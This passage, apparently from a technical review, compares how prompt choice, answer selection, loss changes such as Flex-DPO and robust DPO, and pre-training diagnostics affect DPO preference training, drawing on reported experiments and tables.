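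| How the two answers are chosen | UltraFeedback (60,000 prompts) | Skywork (80,000) | Both (140,000) | Tülu 3 (272,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +3.3 | +4.1 | +5.2 |
| Best of four and a random other | +3.6 | +4.8 | +5.4 | +5.1 |
| Best and worst of 30 | +11.1 | +10.8 | +12.5 | +13.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B's answer and Qwen 3 0.6B's | +13.7 | +14.9 | +14.5 | +12.4 |
| DeltaUCB | +12.0 | +9.5 | +10.5 | +11.4 |

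DeltaUCB, one of their own methods, predicts the quality of each answer and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. It then picks the two answers whose quality could plausibly differ the most.

Changing the prompts moved the average by at most three points in any row, while changing how the answers were chosen moved it by about nine to twelve points in any column. The best prompt collection depends on the method, and each of the four comes first in at least one row. Some of these differences are probably noise. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the DeltaUCB run on UltraFeedback's prompts with five random seeds, the average gain was 10.1 points, about two below the figure in the table.

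The selection method seems to matter so much because it affects how far apart the two answers in a pair are in quality. A method designed to find the best answers picked pairs that the judge rated 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5 on average, and training on them added only 2.3 points on UltraFeedback's prompts. DeltaUCB's pairs averaged 4.71 and 2.11. These results are hard to reconcile with *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which concludes that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the quality of the rejected ones may have limited impact.

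Averages can hide a benefit from matching prompts. The developers of the starting model assembled the Tülu 3 prompts for their own preference training, so these prompts should suit the model best. In four of the five rows, they improved IFEval scores more than UltraFeedback's prompts did. With the best and worst of 30 answers, for example, the model gained 6.7 points on IFEval with Tülu 3's prompts and lost 1.6 with UltraFeedback's. Djuhera and colleagues likewise found that TuluDPO, which appears to use the same prompts, raised IFEval scores more than any other dataset for both Llama and Qwen. However, the Tülu 3 collection is more than four times the size of UltraFeedback, which may explain part of the difference.

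The results suggest that a team choosing between general-purpose sets should focus more on the answers than the prompts. All four collections are broad, so the results provide little evidence about narrow sets, such as one that contains only programming problems.

### Reusing and repeating prompts

The simplest way to match a model's earlier training is to reuse its SFT prompts. *Holistic Capability Preservation* (2025) describes a DPO set of 20,000 examples that mixes prompts from the SFT data with new ones from a private collection of subjective questions. The mix was meant to be diverse and representative. The model improved after training on it, but without a run on either kind of prompt alone, the result doesn't show whether the mixture was responsible.

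Repeating prompts seems to be a poor way to enlarge a DPO dataset. In *Every FLOP Counts*, the Ling Team at Ant Group (2025) sampled extra answers to existing prompts at different levels of randomness and added them to the training data. Performance fell slightly, and the team recommends using diverse, unique prompts instead, though it gives no figures for this comparison.

### Difficulty relative to the model

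A prompt can match a model's earlier training in topic and still be too hard for it. In *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt from the model and averaged their scores from a reward model, treating prompts with low averages as hard. They then built DPO pairs from the best and worst of five of the model's own answers. They varied the prompts but kept the source of the answers and the labelling method the same.

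One experiment compared the hardest quarter of the prompts with random samples of the same size from the rest. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 18.10 | 24.23 | 29.53 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.63 | 25.96 | 28.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.75 | 34.31 | 34.76 |

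Hard prompts improved all three models, but two of them gained less from hard prompts than from easier ones. Llama gained about as much from either. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Llama's greater ability. If they are right, difficulty is another reason why the same prompts suit one model better than another.

Dropping hard prompts can even help. Tülu scored 34.37 when trained on all the prompts, 33.48 on a random 30% and 38.89 on the easiest 30%. Mistral followed the same pattern, scoring 29.24, 27.88 and 31.43. Both models also scored highest on Arena-Hard when trained on the easiest 30%.

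Attempts to improve the chosen answers to hard prompts did not raise Tülu's score, which makes poor chosen answers a less likely explanation. Picking the chosen answer from 20 samples instead of five did not help. Taking it from Llama-3-70B-Instruct left the score at 34.41 in one setting and lowered it to 26.08 in another. Starting with easy prompts and moving on to harder ones did not raise the score either.

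It is uncertain what this measure of difficulty captures, because a reward model learns only from differences between answers to the same prompt, so comparing average rewards across prompts has no firm basis in theory. In practice, the measure seems to work reasonably well. Xiao and colleagues sorted 800 prompts into four levels of difficulty, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed with theirs in more than 85% of cases. The hardest quarters of prompts for Tülu and Llama had over 9,000 in common, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

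The choice of test is a larger problem for a specialised model. The prompts that count as easy may be those that resemble AlpacaEval's general chat requests. If a team's target prompts are hard, discarding hard prompts would remove its most relevant data. For problems with definite answers, such as those in mathematics and code, the Ling Team selects ones of intermediate difficulty, for example those its model solves 20 to 60% of the time. These problems reliably yield both right and wrong answers for a pair.

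### Balancing domains within a dataset

A dataset can degrade performance in some domains if its chosen and rejected answers are unevenly distributed, even when the prompts match the target use exactly. *Empowering LLMs in Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a booking assistant built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One component decides whether a customer is asking about attractions, hotels, restaurants, taxis or trains, another extracts details such as the area and price, and a third writes the reply.

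After SFT, they collected the first component's mistakes on a separate set of conversations and turned them into preference pairs, with the correct domain as the chosen answer and the model's wrong guess as the rejected one. Most mistakes involved requests about hotels and trains, so most of the chosen answers were one of those two domains, and most of the rejected answers were one of the other three. The table shows how often the whole system gave customers all the information they asked for.

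| | Attractions | Hotels | Restaurants | Taxis | Trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.2 | 74.8 | 85.3 | 85.1 | 78.1 |
| DPO on the model's mistakes | 71.0 | 75.2 | 79.1 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| DPO with balanced rejected answers | 83.7 | 76.7 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 78.4 |

DPO slightly improved the two domains that had caused trouble and damaged the other three. The mechanism is probably the same as in the invented example with a shared parameter. If "attraction" is nearly always a wrong answer in the preference data, the model can lower the loss by making that answer less likely everywhere, including when a customer is asking about an attraction.

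To correct this, Feng and colleagues created more wrong answers until the rejected answers had the same mix of domains as the SFT data, and the losses disappeared. They then used DPO to train the component that extracts details. Training on its mistakes alone lowered the success rate in all five domains, from 83.7 to 69.4 for attractions. Training on balanced pairs raised it in all five, to 90.2 for attractions. The implicit reward of the chosen answers dropped below zero only in the unbalanced run.

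Balancing also enlarged the dataset, so the extra pairs may explain some of the improvement. But the unbalanced runs alone show that counting the prompts in each domain is not enough. The answers need counting too. This is easy when each answer names a domain but much harder for free text, where the imbalance may be in a feature such as length, as it was in Kutalev and Markoff's summarisation pairs.

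## Changing the answers, the starting model or the loss

A team that has to keep its prompts can still replace the recorded answers, prepare the starting model so that it is more likely to produce answers like them, or alter the DPO loss. None of these changes supplies preferences for target prompts. At best, they remove the mismatch between the recorded answers and the model's own, or limit how much training on source prompts changes the model's behaviour on other prompts.

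### SFT before DPO

SFT on the chosen answers raises their probability before DPO begins, which reduces the mismatch between the recorded answers and the model's own. Xu and colleagues tested this in 2024 on SafeRLHF, a set of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They marked the more helpful answer in each pair as chosen if both were safe, and the safer answer otherwise. Their starting model was Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca's general instructions. The table shows how often each trained model answered safely and its helpfulness score from a reward model. A score of zero is the level of a model released by the dataset's developers.

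| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on Alpaca and on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, first round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, second round | 99.7% | −3.27 |
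| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| SFT on Alpaca and on safe answers, then PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO straight from the Alpaca model made it somewhat safer but much less helpful. With the extra round of SFT before DPO, the model was safer and more helpful than the Alpaca model. Part of that gain came from SFT. Elsewhere, Xu and colleagues list a Llama 2 model that was safe 52.1% of the time after SFT and scored −2.12 for helpfulness, which looks like the model after the extra round. If so, DPO raised that model's safety by about 20 percentage points and made it slightly more helpful. It raised the Alpaca model's safety by about 14 points but lowered its helpfulness score by 1.57.

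Filtering the pairs mattered about as much. When both answers in a pair are unsafe, DPO rewards an unsafe answer. Dropping these pairs gave the best helpfulness of any DPO run. Also dropping the pairs in which both answers were safe raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by more than five points, probably because those were the only remaining pairs in which helpfulness decided the label.

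The extra SFT requires another training run, and the model learns to imitate the chosen answers whatever their quality. In the Delta Learning experiment, SFT on answers from weaker models made both Llama models worse. SFT on source data also does not close the domain gap. OLMo's cooking answers improved after SFT on engineering answers, but DPO on engineering pairs then removed the improvement.

### Iterative DPO

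Instead of making the recorded answers familiar, a team can discard them and have the model write new ones. Iterative DPO does this repeatedly:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model or, for code, by running tests.
3. Pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO, using its current version as the reference model.
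5. Go back to the first step with the newly trained model.

Training each round on answers the model has just written removes most of the response shift. However, it requires a lot of sampling, and the quality of the labels is limited by the quality of the scorer.

Xu and colleagues ran four rounds of DPO on the safety prompts, starting from the model trained with SFT on safe answers. After the first round, 86.7% of answers were safe, up from 71.8% with the recorded pairs, but helpfulness fell from −1.62 to −3.22. By the fourth round, the model was almost perfectly safe but still less helpful than the original Alpaca model. PPO was just as safe and far more helpful.

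On HH-RLHF, which has more ordinary requests, the benefit of iterative DPO depended on the judge. Under a reward model not used in training, Llama-2-7B scored 0.611 after DPO and 0.678 after iterative DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, each model's answers beat the dataset's chosen answers in 55% of comparisons, and the iterative model lost slightly more often.

The method failed on programming when Xu and colleagues trained CodeLlama models on APPS and on CodeContests, a harder set of competition problems. The APPS figures below show the share of introductory problems that at least one of five programs solved. For CodeContests, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted at most ten that passed the public tests.

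| | SFT | DPO on supplied programs | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, 7B model | 30.0% | | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, 13B model | 33.7% | | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, 34B model | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, 34B model | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After one epoch of training on the correct and incorrect programs included in CodeContests, the DPO model wrote many meaningless fragments and solved no problems. Iterative DPO produced a model that solved some problems but scored only a fifth as high as the SFT model.

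Wrong labels can't be the cause, because the tests identify correct programs almost perfectly. On APPS, one possible cause is that Xu and colleagues used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer when the model failed a problem five times out of five. The hardest problems therefore still paired an off-policy answer with the model's own attempt, a combination that lowered Baichuan2-33B's SuperCLUE score by seven points. Correct and incorrect programs for the same problem may also be very similar, and training on such similar pairs can make the chosen answers less likely. Nobody seems to have tested either explanation on these models.

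CodeLlama and Llama 2 date from 2023, and results on later models are better. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, two rounds raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate by about 20 points, though one round slightly lowered the win rate of Phi-2, a much weaker model. The procedure is now routine. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) applies three rounds to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a reward model labels newly generated answers in each round.

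*TPMM-DPO* (2026) also runs three rounds, on Llama 3.2 3B, but changes the reference model. Ordinary iterative DPO measures each round's movement only from the latest model, so several small steps can add up to a large departure from the original. TPMM-DPO instead uses learned weights to merge the current model with earlier versions, and uses the merged model as the next reference.

Only one of these newer experiments tested prompts from outside the training distribution. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and replaced only the chosen answers, first with the best of the starting model's samples and then with the best from the newly trained model. Each replacement raised the reward of the final model's answers on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution prompts. A reward model had also picked the training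 answers, so these scores are weaker evidence than an independent judge's would be.

### Better chosen answers

The last experiment suggests that chosen answers may deserve more attention than rejected ones. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tests this directly, again with the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the researchers built preference pairs from different ranks. They used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and, separately, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval scores, averaged over three runs.

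| Chosen and rejected answers | UltraFeedback, AlpacaEval 2 | UltraFeedback, IFEval | Open Assistant, AlpacaEval 2 | Open Assistant, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 74.3 | 12.7 | 74.3 |
| Low and worst | 25.8 | 76.5 | 15.2 | 66.5 |
| High and worst | 30.9 | 77.0 | 17.4 | 70.2 |
| Best and worst | 36.5 | 77.4 | 20.9 | 72.3 |
| Best and high | 33.6 | 76.0 | 19.6 | 72.1 |

With UltraFeedback's prompts, improving the chosen answers from "low" to "best" raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers from "high" to "worst" raised it by 2.9 points.

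The last column shows a model getting better at chat and worse at following exact instructions. DPO on Open Assistant lowered the IFEval score by 7.8 points with low-ranked chosen answers and by 2.0 points with the best available ones. UltraFeedback's prompts raised the score even with low-ranked answers, but that set is nine times larger, so the prompts may not account for the whole gain.

Improving the chosen answer usually also widens the gap between it and the rejected one. To separate the two effects, the researchers built further sets from UltraFeedback in which both answers improved together. Better answers raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 24.3 to 33.0 (8.7 points) when the gap was wide, and from 21.3 to 28.4 (7.1 points) when it was narrow. When the researchers kept the chosen answers identical and widened the gap by picking worse rejected ones, the score rose by only 0.8 to 1.4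 points.

The theory in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* may reconcile this with Melikidze and colleagues' small gains from pairs of two excellent answers. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions from which the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come. If the two are independent and the model can represent any distribution, the DPO loss is lowest at

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

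If chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the model learns nothing. Once the two distributions clearly differ, making the rejected answers even worse may change the ratio only for answers that nobody would choose. The answers in Melikidze and colleagues' pairs may have been too close in quality for the model to learn much, while even the "narrow" pairs here were far enough apart.

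The researchers also read the formula as a limit on what DPO can achieve. With $\beta = 1$ and rejected answers from the reference model, the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so the model can only copy the chosen answers. But at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the exponent is 10, so the model should strongly favour whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. This is consistent with the Delta Learning result, in which Llama models improved slightly on pairs of answers weaker than their own. The formula applies to each prompt in the data separately and gives no solution for any other prompt.

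One variation keeps the best answers as the chosen ones and has the current model write the rejected ones during training. The paper proves that, for small $\beta$, this is almost the same as SFT on the chosen answers with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, the two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and 74.5 and 74.1 on IFEval. Ordinary DPO, with the worst recorded answers as the rejected ones, scored 77.4 on IFEval, so rejected answers may matter more for following exact instructions than for chat.

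Adding some on-policy data helped most when the chosen answers were already good. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen answers, and from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones. With good chosen answers, GSM8K also rose from 80.8 to 82.2, while TruthfulQA fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further gain. The researchers didn't go above 20% because earlier work had reported instability at higher shares, but in Sun and colleagues' test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best when it was trained only on its own answers.

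Producing good chosen answers requires a strong model to write candidates and a reliable scorer to select from them. A model may still be unable to learn from a high-scoring answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got worse on images when a larger model from its own family supplied the chosen answers.

### An added SFT term

A team can also keep every recorded answer and change what the loss does with it. The commonest change is to add an SFT loss on the chosen answer. For one pair with margin $m$, the total is

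$$-\log\sigma(m) \;-\; \gamma\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the added term. (Yan and colleagues, who analyse this loss, print the last term with the opposite sign, but their gradient agrees with this version.) The upward push on the chosen answer's log-probability becomes $\beta\,\sigma(-m)+\gamma$. The first part fades as the margin grows, while the second stays constant, so training never stops supporting the chosen answer.

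The SFT term doesn't guarantee that the chosen answer becomes more likely. In the worked example from the third section, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 2 nats, the rejected answer's fell by 15, and the DPO loss fell by 0.452. The SFT term adds $2\gamma$ to the loss for the same change, so the total loss still falls if $\gamma$ is below 0.226.

Yan and colleagues report promising results for the SFT term on their toy model. The best evidence from a language model is still the METIS-SPECS experiment, where DPO with an added SFT loss carried over to new answer formats better than either method alone. ORPO, which also includes an SFT loss, transferred worse than DPO from Reddit to news, so the combination is not reliably better. Like SFT before DPO, the term makes the model copy the chosen answers, including bad ones, and it applies only to source prompts.

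### Separate betas for the two answers

Yan and colleagues trace much of DPO's harm to how fast it suppresses rejected answers. Their remedy, Flex-DPO, gives each kind of answer its own $\beta$. Write $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ for how far the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers have moved since training began. The loss for one pair is then

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta^{+}\Delta_w - \beta^{-}\Delta_l\big)$$

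The upward push on the preferred answer's log-probability and the downward push on the rejected answer's are now in the ratio $\beta^+$ to $\beta^-$. With $\beta^+ = 0.1$ and $\beta^- = 0.08$, the downward push is a fifth weaker than the upward one. If the two answers start with the same words, the pushes on those words cancel in ordinary DPO, but here a small upward push remains.

Lowering $\beta^-$ further to 0.08 in the worked example, with the same changes in probability, gives a margin of 1.0 and a loss of 0.313. With $\beta^- = 0.01$, the margin is −0.05 and the loss rises to 0.718, above its starting value. Making the rejected answer less likely then barely lowers the loss, so the model has to make the chosen one more likely. Training comes to resemble SFT, which Yan and colleagues suspect is why very low values hurt performance. When their model wrote Chinese poems, its scores peaked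 near $\beta^- = 0.08$ and fell at lower values, although a value of 0.01 still beat DPO in mathematics.

Flex-DPO also has a theoretical drawback. Its margin is no longer a difference between two rewards, because the term $\beta\log Z(x)$ in DPO's derivation cancels only if both answers have the same $\beta$.

On Baichuan2-33B, Flex-DPO scored 30.1% on MATH and 81.2% on SuperCLUE, compared with 29.9% and 80.2% for DPO. These gains are small and could easily be chance, since the tests had 2,000 and 1,072 problems. The DPO scores match those from the run on the model's own answers, where ordinary DPO already worked well. It would be more useful to test Flex-DPO on the mixed pairs that lowered the same model's SuperCLUE score.

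### Training for the worst case

The changes so far do nothing specific about prompts that differ from the source. Distributionally robust DPO tries to prepare for them without knowing what they will be. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on the training distribution $P_0$. The robust version considers every distribution within some distance $\rho$ of $P_0$ and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

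$$\min_\theta\; \max_{P:\,D(P,P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

When the radius $\rho$ is zero, the method is ordinary DPO. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the method to robust control, in which engineers design a controller for the worst plausible behaviour of a machine.

The distance $D$ determines which shifts count as close. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) uses total variation, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Its algorithm takes a small batch of pairs, finds the weights within $\rho$ of equal weighting that make the average loss highest, and trains on the weighted batch. Suppose four pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, an average of 0.6. With $\rho = 0.25$, the worst case moves all the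 weight from the first pair to the last, which raises the average loss to 0.85.

Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B on a mixture of public preference data and tested them on other datasets. The robust versions did better out of domain on average, with the clearest gains in reasoning. Reweighting can prepare a model for a different mix of the prompts in its training data, but it cannot add kinds of prompt that the data lack, such as cooking questions. Pairs with wrong labels also tend to have high losses, so the method may give them extra weight.

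Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, offer two versions of DPO for shifts in preferences. One uses the KL divergence and, again, only reweights existing pairs. The other uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures both how much probability moves and how far, and so allows for pairs slightly different from any in the data. For a simplified class of models, they prove that the error in the learned parameters shrinks with the fourth root of the number of pairs, so halving the guaranteed error takes sixteen times as much data.

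*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that most of this protection is unnecessary. Uncertainty about prompts and answers shrinks as a team collects more data, it argues, but people's disagreements remain, so only the labels need protecting. That holds if the new data come from the target use; collecting more engineering questions, for example, would not reduce a team's uncertainty about cooking questions.

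### Three levels of shift in TPO

*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) divides the shift into three levels, each with its own radius and change to the loss. The methods above treat it as a single quantity or protect against only one kind of shift.

A *group-level* shift changes the proportions of different kinds of data. For example, a topic might make up 3% of the training data but a sixth of the requests when the model is in use. TPO gives more weight to the groups with the highest losses. A *prompt-level* shift changes the prompts within a group. For this kind of shift, TPO slightly alters the prompt's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model) in whichever direction raises the loss, then trains on the altered prompt.

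A *preference-level* shift changes which answer people prefer. TPO assumes that up to a share $\rho$ of the labels could flip, and for one pair the worst-case loss has a simple form:

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho\,\max(m,0)$$

The second term gives the loss a minimum at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, or 2.9 if one label in twenty is assumed to be flipped, whereas without it a larger margin always lowers the loss. DPO would settle on the same margin if people had preferred the other answer in 5% of comparisons. Because the best margin is finite, $\beta$ again has some control over how far the model moves, even when every pair has only one label. The limit is loose, since at $\beta = 0.1$ a margin of 2.9 still allows the log-ratio of the two answers' probabilities to shift by 29 nats from the starting model.

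Jian and Yang built their main test from short social-media posts labelled with emotions. Models continued each post from its first four tokens, and a reward that favoured fear over anger ranked the completions. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym. The combined test also evened out the groups and made the reward favour anger. The table shows how often each model's implicit reward ranked the answers correctly, with Xu, Vemuri and colleagues' Wasserstein version for comparison.

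| | DPO | Wasserstein DPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, no shift | 86.87 | 84.87 | 86.95 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, prompt shift | 83.17 | 85.08 | 85.47 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, combined shift | 82.60 | 84.21 | 85.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, no shift | 88.75 | 87.53 | 90.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, prompt shift | 87.81 | 87.78 | 89.14 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, combined shift | 87.44 | 86.71 | 88.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no shift | 85.24 | | 90.55 |
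| Llama-3.2-3B, prompt shift | 86.20 | | 91.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, combined shift | 83.43 | | 88.66 |

Training a model for the worst case usually lowers its average performance. Without a shift, Wasserstein DPO lost 2.0 points on Qwen and 1.2 on Llama-3.2-1B, and it gained nothing on Llama under shift. TPO does not show this drop in performance.

Yet TPO's gains may have little to do with domain shift. On Llama-3.2-3B, it gained 5.3 points without any shift and an average of 5.2 across the shifted tests, which suggests it is a better training method in general. But both Qwen models gained more under shift, as the theory predicts. The parts of TPO also do not always work best against the kind of shift they target. When the reward changed from fear to anger, which is a preference shift, Qwen-0.5B scored 83.28 with only the preference-level part and 85.02 with only the prompt-level part.

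The shifts were also mild. Replacing a word with a synonym lowered DPO's accuracy by less than a point on Llama-3.2-1B and raised it on Llama-3.2-3B. Moving from Reddit posts to news articles is a much larger change, and a small alteration to an embedding may not resemble it. Jian and Yang acknowledge that such alterations may not capture every kind of variation in real prompts.

In a test closer to ordinary use, they trained models on UltraFeedback's prompts with the models' own answers. With the best setting, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6 on IFEval after TPO and 75.4 after DPO, and the two methods differed by at most 1.2 points on each of the other five tests. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 28.8 on the same six tests with TPO, 28.3 with DPO and 29.0 with Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy pairs that had been the weakest on this model in the emotion test. These comparisons leave out the starting models'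 scores, so they can't show whether any of the methods prevented degradation.

TPO added about 15 minutes to a training run for the 1-billion-parameter model on two H100 processors, mostly for altering the prompts. Anyone using TPO must also choose three radii, and too large a preference-level radius makes the model worse. Jian and Yang chose theirs using held-out pairs from the source distribution. Testing on such pairs can show whether a radius harms the model on familiar prompts, but not how far the target prompts will differ.

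## How to detect harm before and after training

Before running DPO, a team can measure several properties of its preference data using only the starting model and a judge. The measures that have predicted results so far all concern the answers. The distance between source and target prompts could plausibly predict results too, but this is almost untested.

### Probability and similarity of the answers

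The check that takes the least compute is to compare the average log-probability per token that the starting model assigns to the chosen and rejected answers with the average it assigns to its own answers. Many papers convert this average to *perplexity*, which is $e$ raised to the power of minus the average. Baichuan2-33B's own solutions to the MATH problems had a perplexity of about 1.4, and the official solutions had a perplexity of about 3.6.

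The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two ways of teaching a language model to refuse unsafe requests, and in one of them high perplexity and harm occurred together. Chosen refusals written by people had high perplexity, and the model trained on them refused too often and lost other abilities. Neither problem appeared when the model wrote the chosen refusals itself, guided by a system prompt. The two kinds of refusal may also have differed in content, so perplexity may not fully explain the result.

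*DCRM* looked for predictors more systematically. It built many sets of preference pairs from the same UltraFeedback prompts, trained small chat models on them, and compared each set's properties with the resulting change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

| Average over the dataset's pairs | Correlation with the change in win rate |
|---|---|
| Difference in log-probability between the two answers | −0.55 |
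| Number of token edits needed to turn one answer into the other | −0.51 |
| Difference in reward-model score | 0.43 |
| All three combined | 0.59 |

The combined measure, also called DCRM, divides the reward difference by the other two:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 0.5}{\text{edits} + \text{log-probability difference} + 1}$$

A high value means the answers differ mainly in quality. A correlation of 0.59 accounts for about a third of the variation in results, so the measure is better for ranking datasets than for predicting harm. Training on the dataset with the lowest value reduced Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's win rate from 14.15 to 10.31 but raised LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's from 12.57 to 13.26.

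All these starting models had already been trained to chat. Zephyr, which had only been through SFT, gained most from UltraFeedback's recorded answers, where the two answers in a pair differ widely in log-probability. A small difference in log-probability may therefore be a good sign for some models and a bad one for others.

CHES, the similarity score from Razin, Malladi and colleagues, predicts which preference pairs will make their chosen answers less likely. In their safety experiment, removing high-scoring pairs preserved refusals better than adding an SFT term to the loss. But chosen answers can become less likely without harming the model, as they did in Baichuan2-13B's best run.

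Teams can also check the labels for shortcuts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) warns that when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, their habits can bias the whole dataset. It proposes measuring how often a single irrelevant feature would identify the chosen answer. Suppose 80% of chosen answers and 30% of rejected ones contain a bulleted list. Picking the answer with a list, and breaking ties at random, would then be right in $(1 + 0.8 - 0.3)/2 = 75\%$ of pairs. The team should expect more lists after training, including on prompts where nobody wants them.

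### The boundary test

Sun and colleagues designed a test to decide whether a model will learn more from the dataset's answers or from its own. It has five steps:

1. Take a sample of prompts for which the dataset has answers. Sun and colleagues used 2,000 held-out prompts from UltraFeedback.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the current model.
3. Have a judge model compare each of these with each of the dataset's two answers, making four comparisons per prompt.
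4. Calculate the share of all comparisons that the model's answers win. This is the boundary score.
5. If the score is below 0.5, train on the dataset's answers. Otherwise, train on the model's own.

(One caption in the paper defines the score as the dataset's share of wins, but only the definition above fits the procedure and the results.)

The test is based on an ideal distribution in which better answers are always more probable. The training data should come from whichever source ranks answers more like this ideal. Sun and colleagues assume that the model always gives its own answers a higher probability than the dataset's, and that the dataset's source does the reverse. To check whether the model ranks a pair correctly, they then only need to check whether the judge prefers the model's answer. The first assumption held in 84 to 97% of comparisons for the models they checked.

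The table shows boundary scores for five models at three points in training. The source in brackets is the one that then gave the higher win rate after DPO.

| | Before DPO | After a round on the dataset's answers | After a round on its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.62 (own) | 0.66 (own) | 0.69 (own) |
| Zephyr | 0.40 (dataset) | 0.66 (own) | 0.58 (dataset) |
| Phi-2 | 0.23 (dataset) | 0.25 (dataset) | 0.23 (dataset) |
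| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 (dataset) | 0.47 (dataset) | 0.38 (dataset) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.22 (dataset) | 0.26 (dataset) | 0.24 (dataset) |

The verdict matched the result in 14 of the 15 DPO cases, and in eight of nine when SLiC-HF replaced DPO. This is a good record, but always choosing the dataset's answers would have been right in 11 of the 15 DPO cases, and in four of the 14 matches the two win rates differed by less than 0.6 points. The most impressive prediction is for Zephyr, where the score rose from 0.40 to 0.66 after a round of training on the dataset's answers, and the better source changed as predicted.

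The one miss also involved Zephyr. The judge, PairRM, preferred Zephyr's answers in 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo compared Zephyr's answers only with the dataset's chosen answers and preferred Zephyr's in 46% of comparisons, after a correction for length. The result can therefore depend on the judge and on which of the dataset's answers are used for comparison.

The test takes an estimated 3.2% of the compute needed for one pass of DPO training. It compares two sources of answers but does not predict whether either will improve the model. For Pythia, it correctly ranked the dataset's answers higher, yet the first round lowered the win rate with both sources. It also holds the prompts fixed, so it can't show whether they suit the target use.

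### Distance between prompts

A team could measure a domain gap directly by converting source and target prompts to vectors that capture their meaning and comparing the two groups, or by training a classifier to tell source prompts from target prompts. If the classifier does little better than chance, the two sets are similar in whatever features it uses.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a distance predicts the effect of DPO. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' work on toxicity, which measured similarity between languages. That measure relied on pairs of matching sentences, which are easy to find for translations but not for engineering and cooking questions.

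The results from Karouzos and colleagues give reason to doubt that distance from the training data alone predicts harm. The researchers describe the move from engineering to cooking questions as a near shift, because both sets come from question-and-answer forums with the same format. Yet DPO made OLMo's cooking answers worse and did not similarly harm its news summaries, which were a more distant shift.

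A distance calculated with a separate embedding model is also the same for every starting model, so it cannot explain why a dataset helps Qwen and harms Llama. Comparing the starting model's gradients on a few hundred source and target pairs would avoid this weakness. But this requires some labelled target pairs, and again nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts the results of finished runs.

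### Pilot runs

A short DPO run on part of the data measures the outcome directly, without requiring a theory about which property of the data matters. *Olmo 3* describes pilots that started with a base mix of 100,000 pairs and removed or upweighted particular domains. Mixes designed by hand this way did better than random samples.
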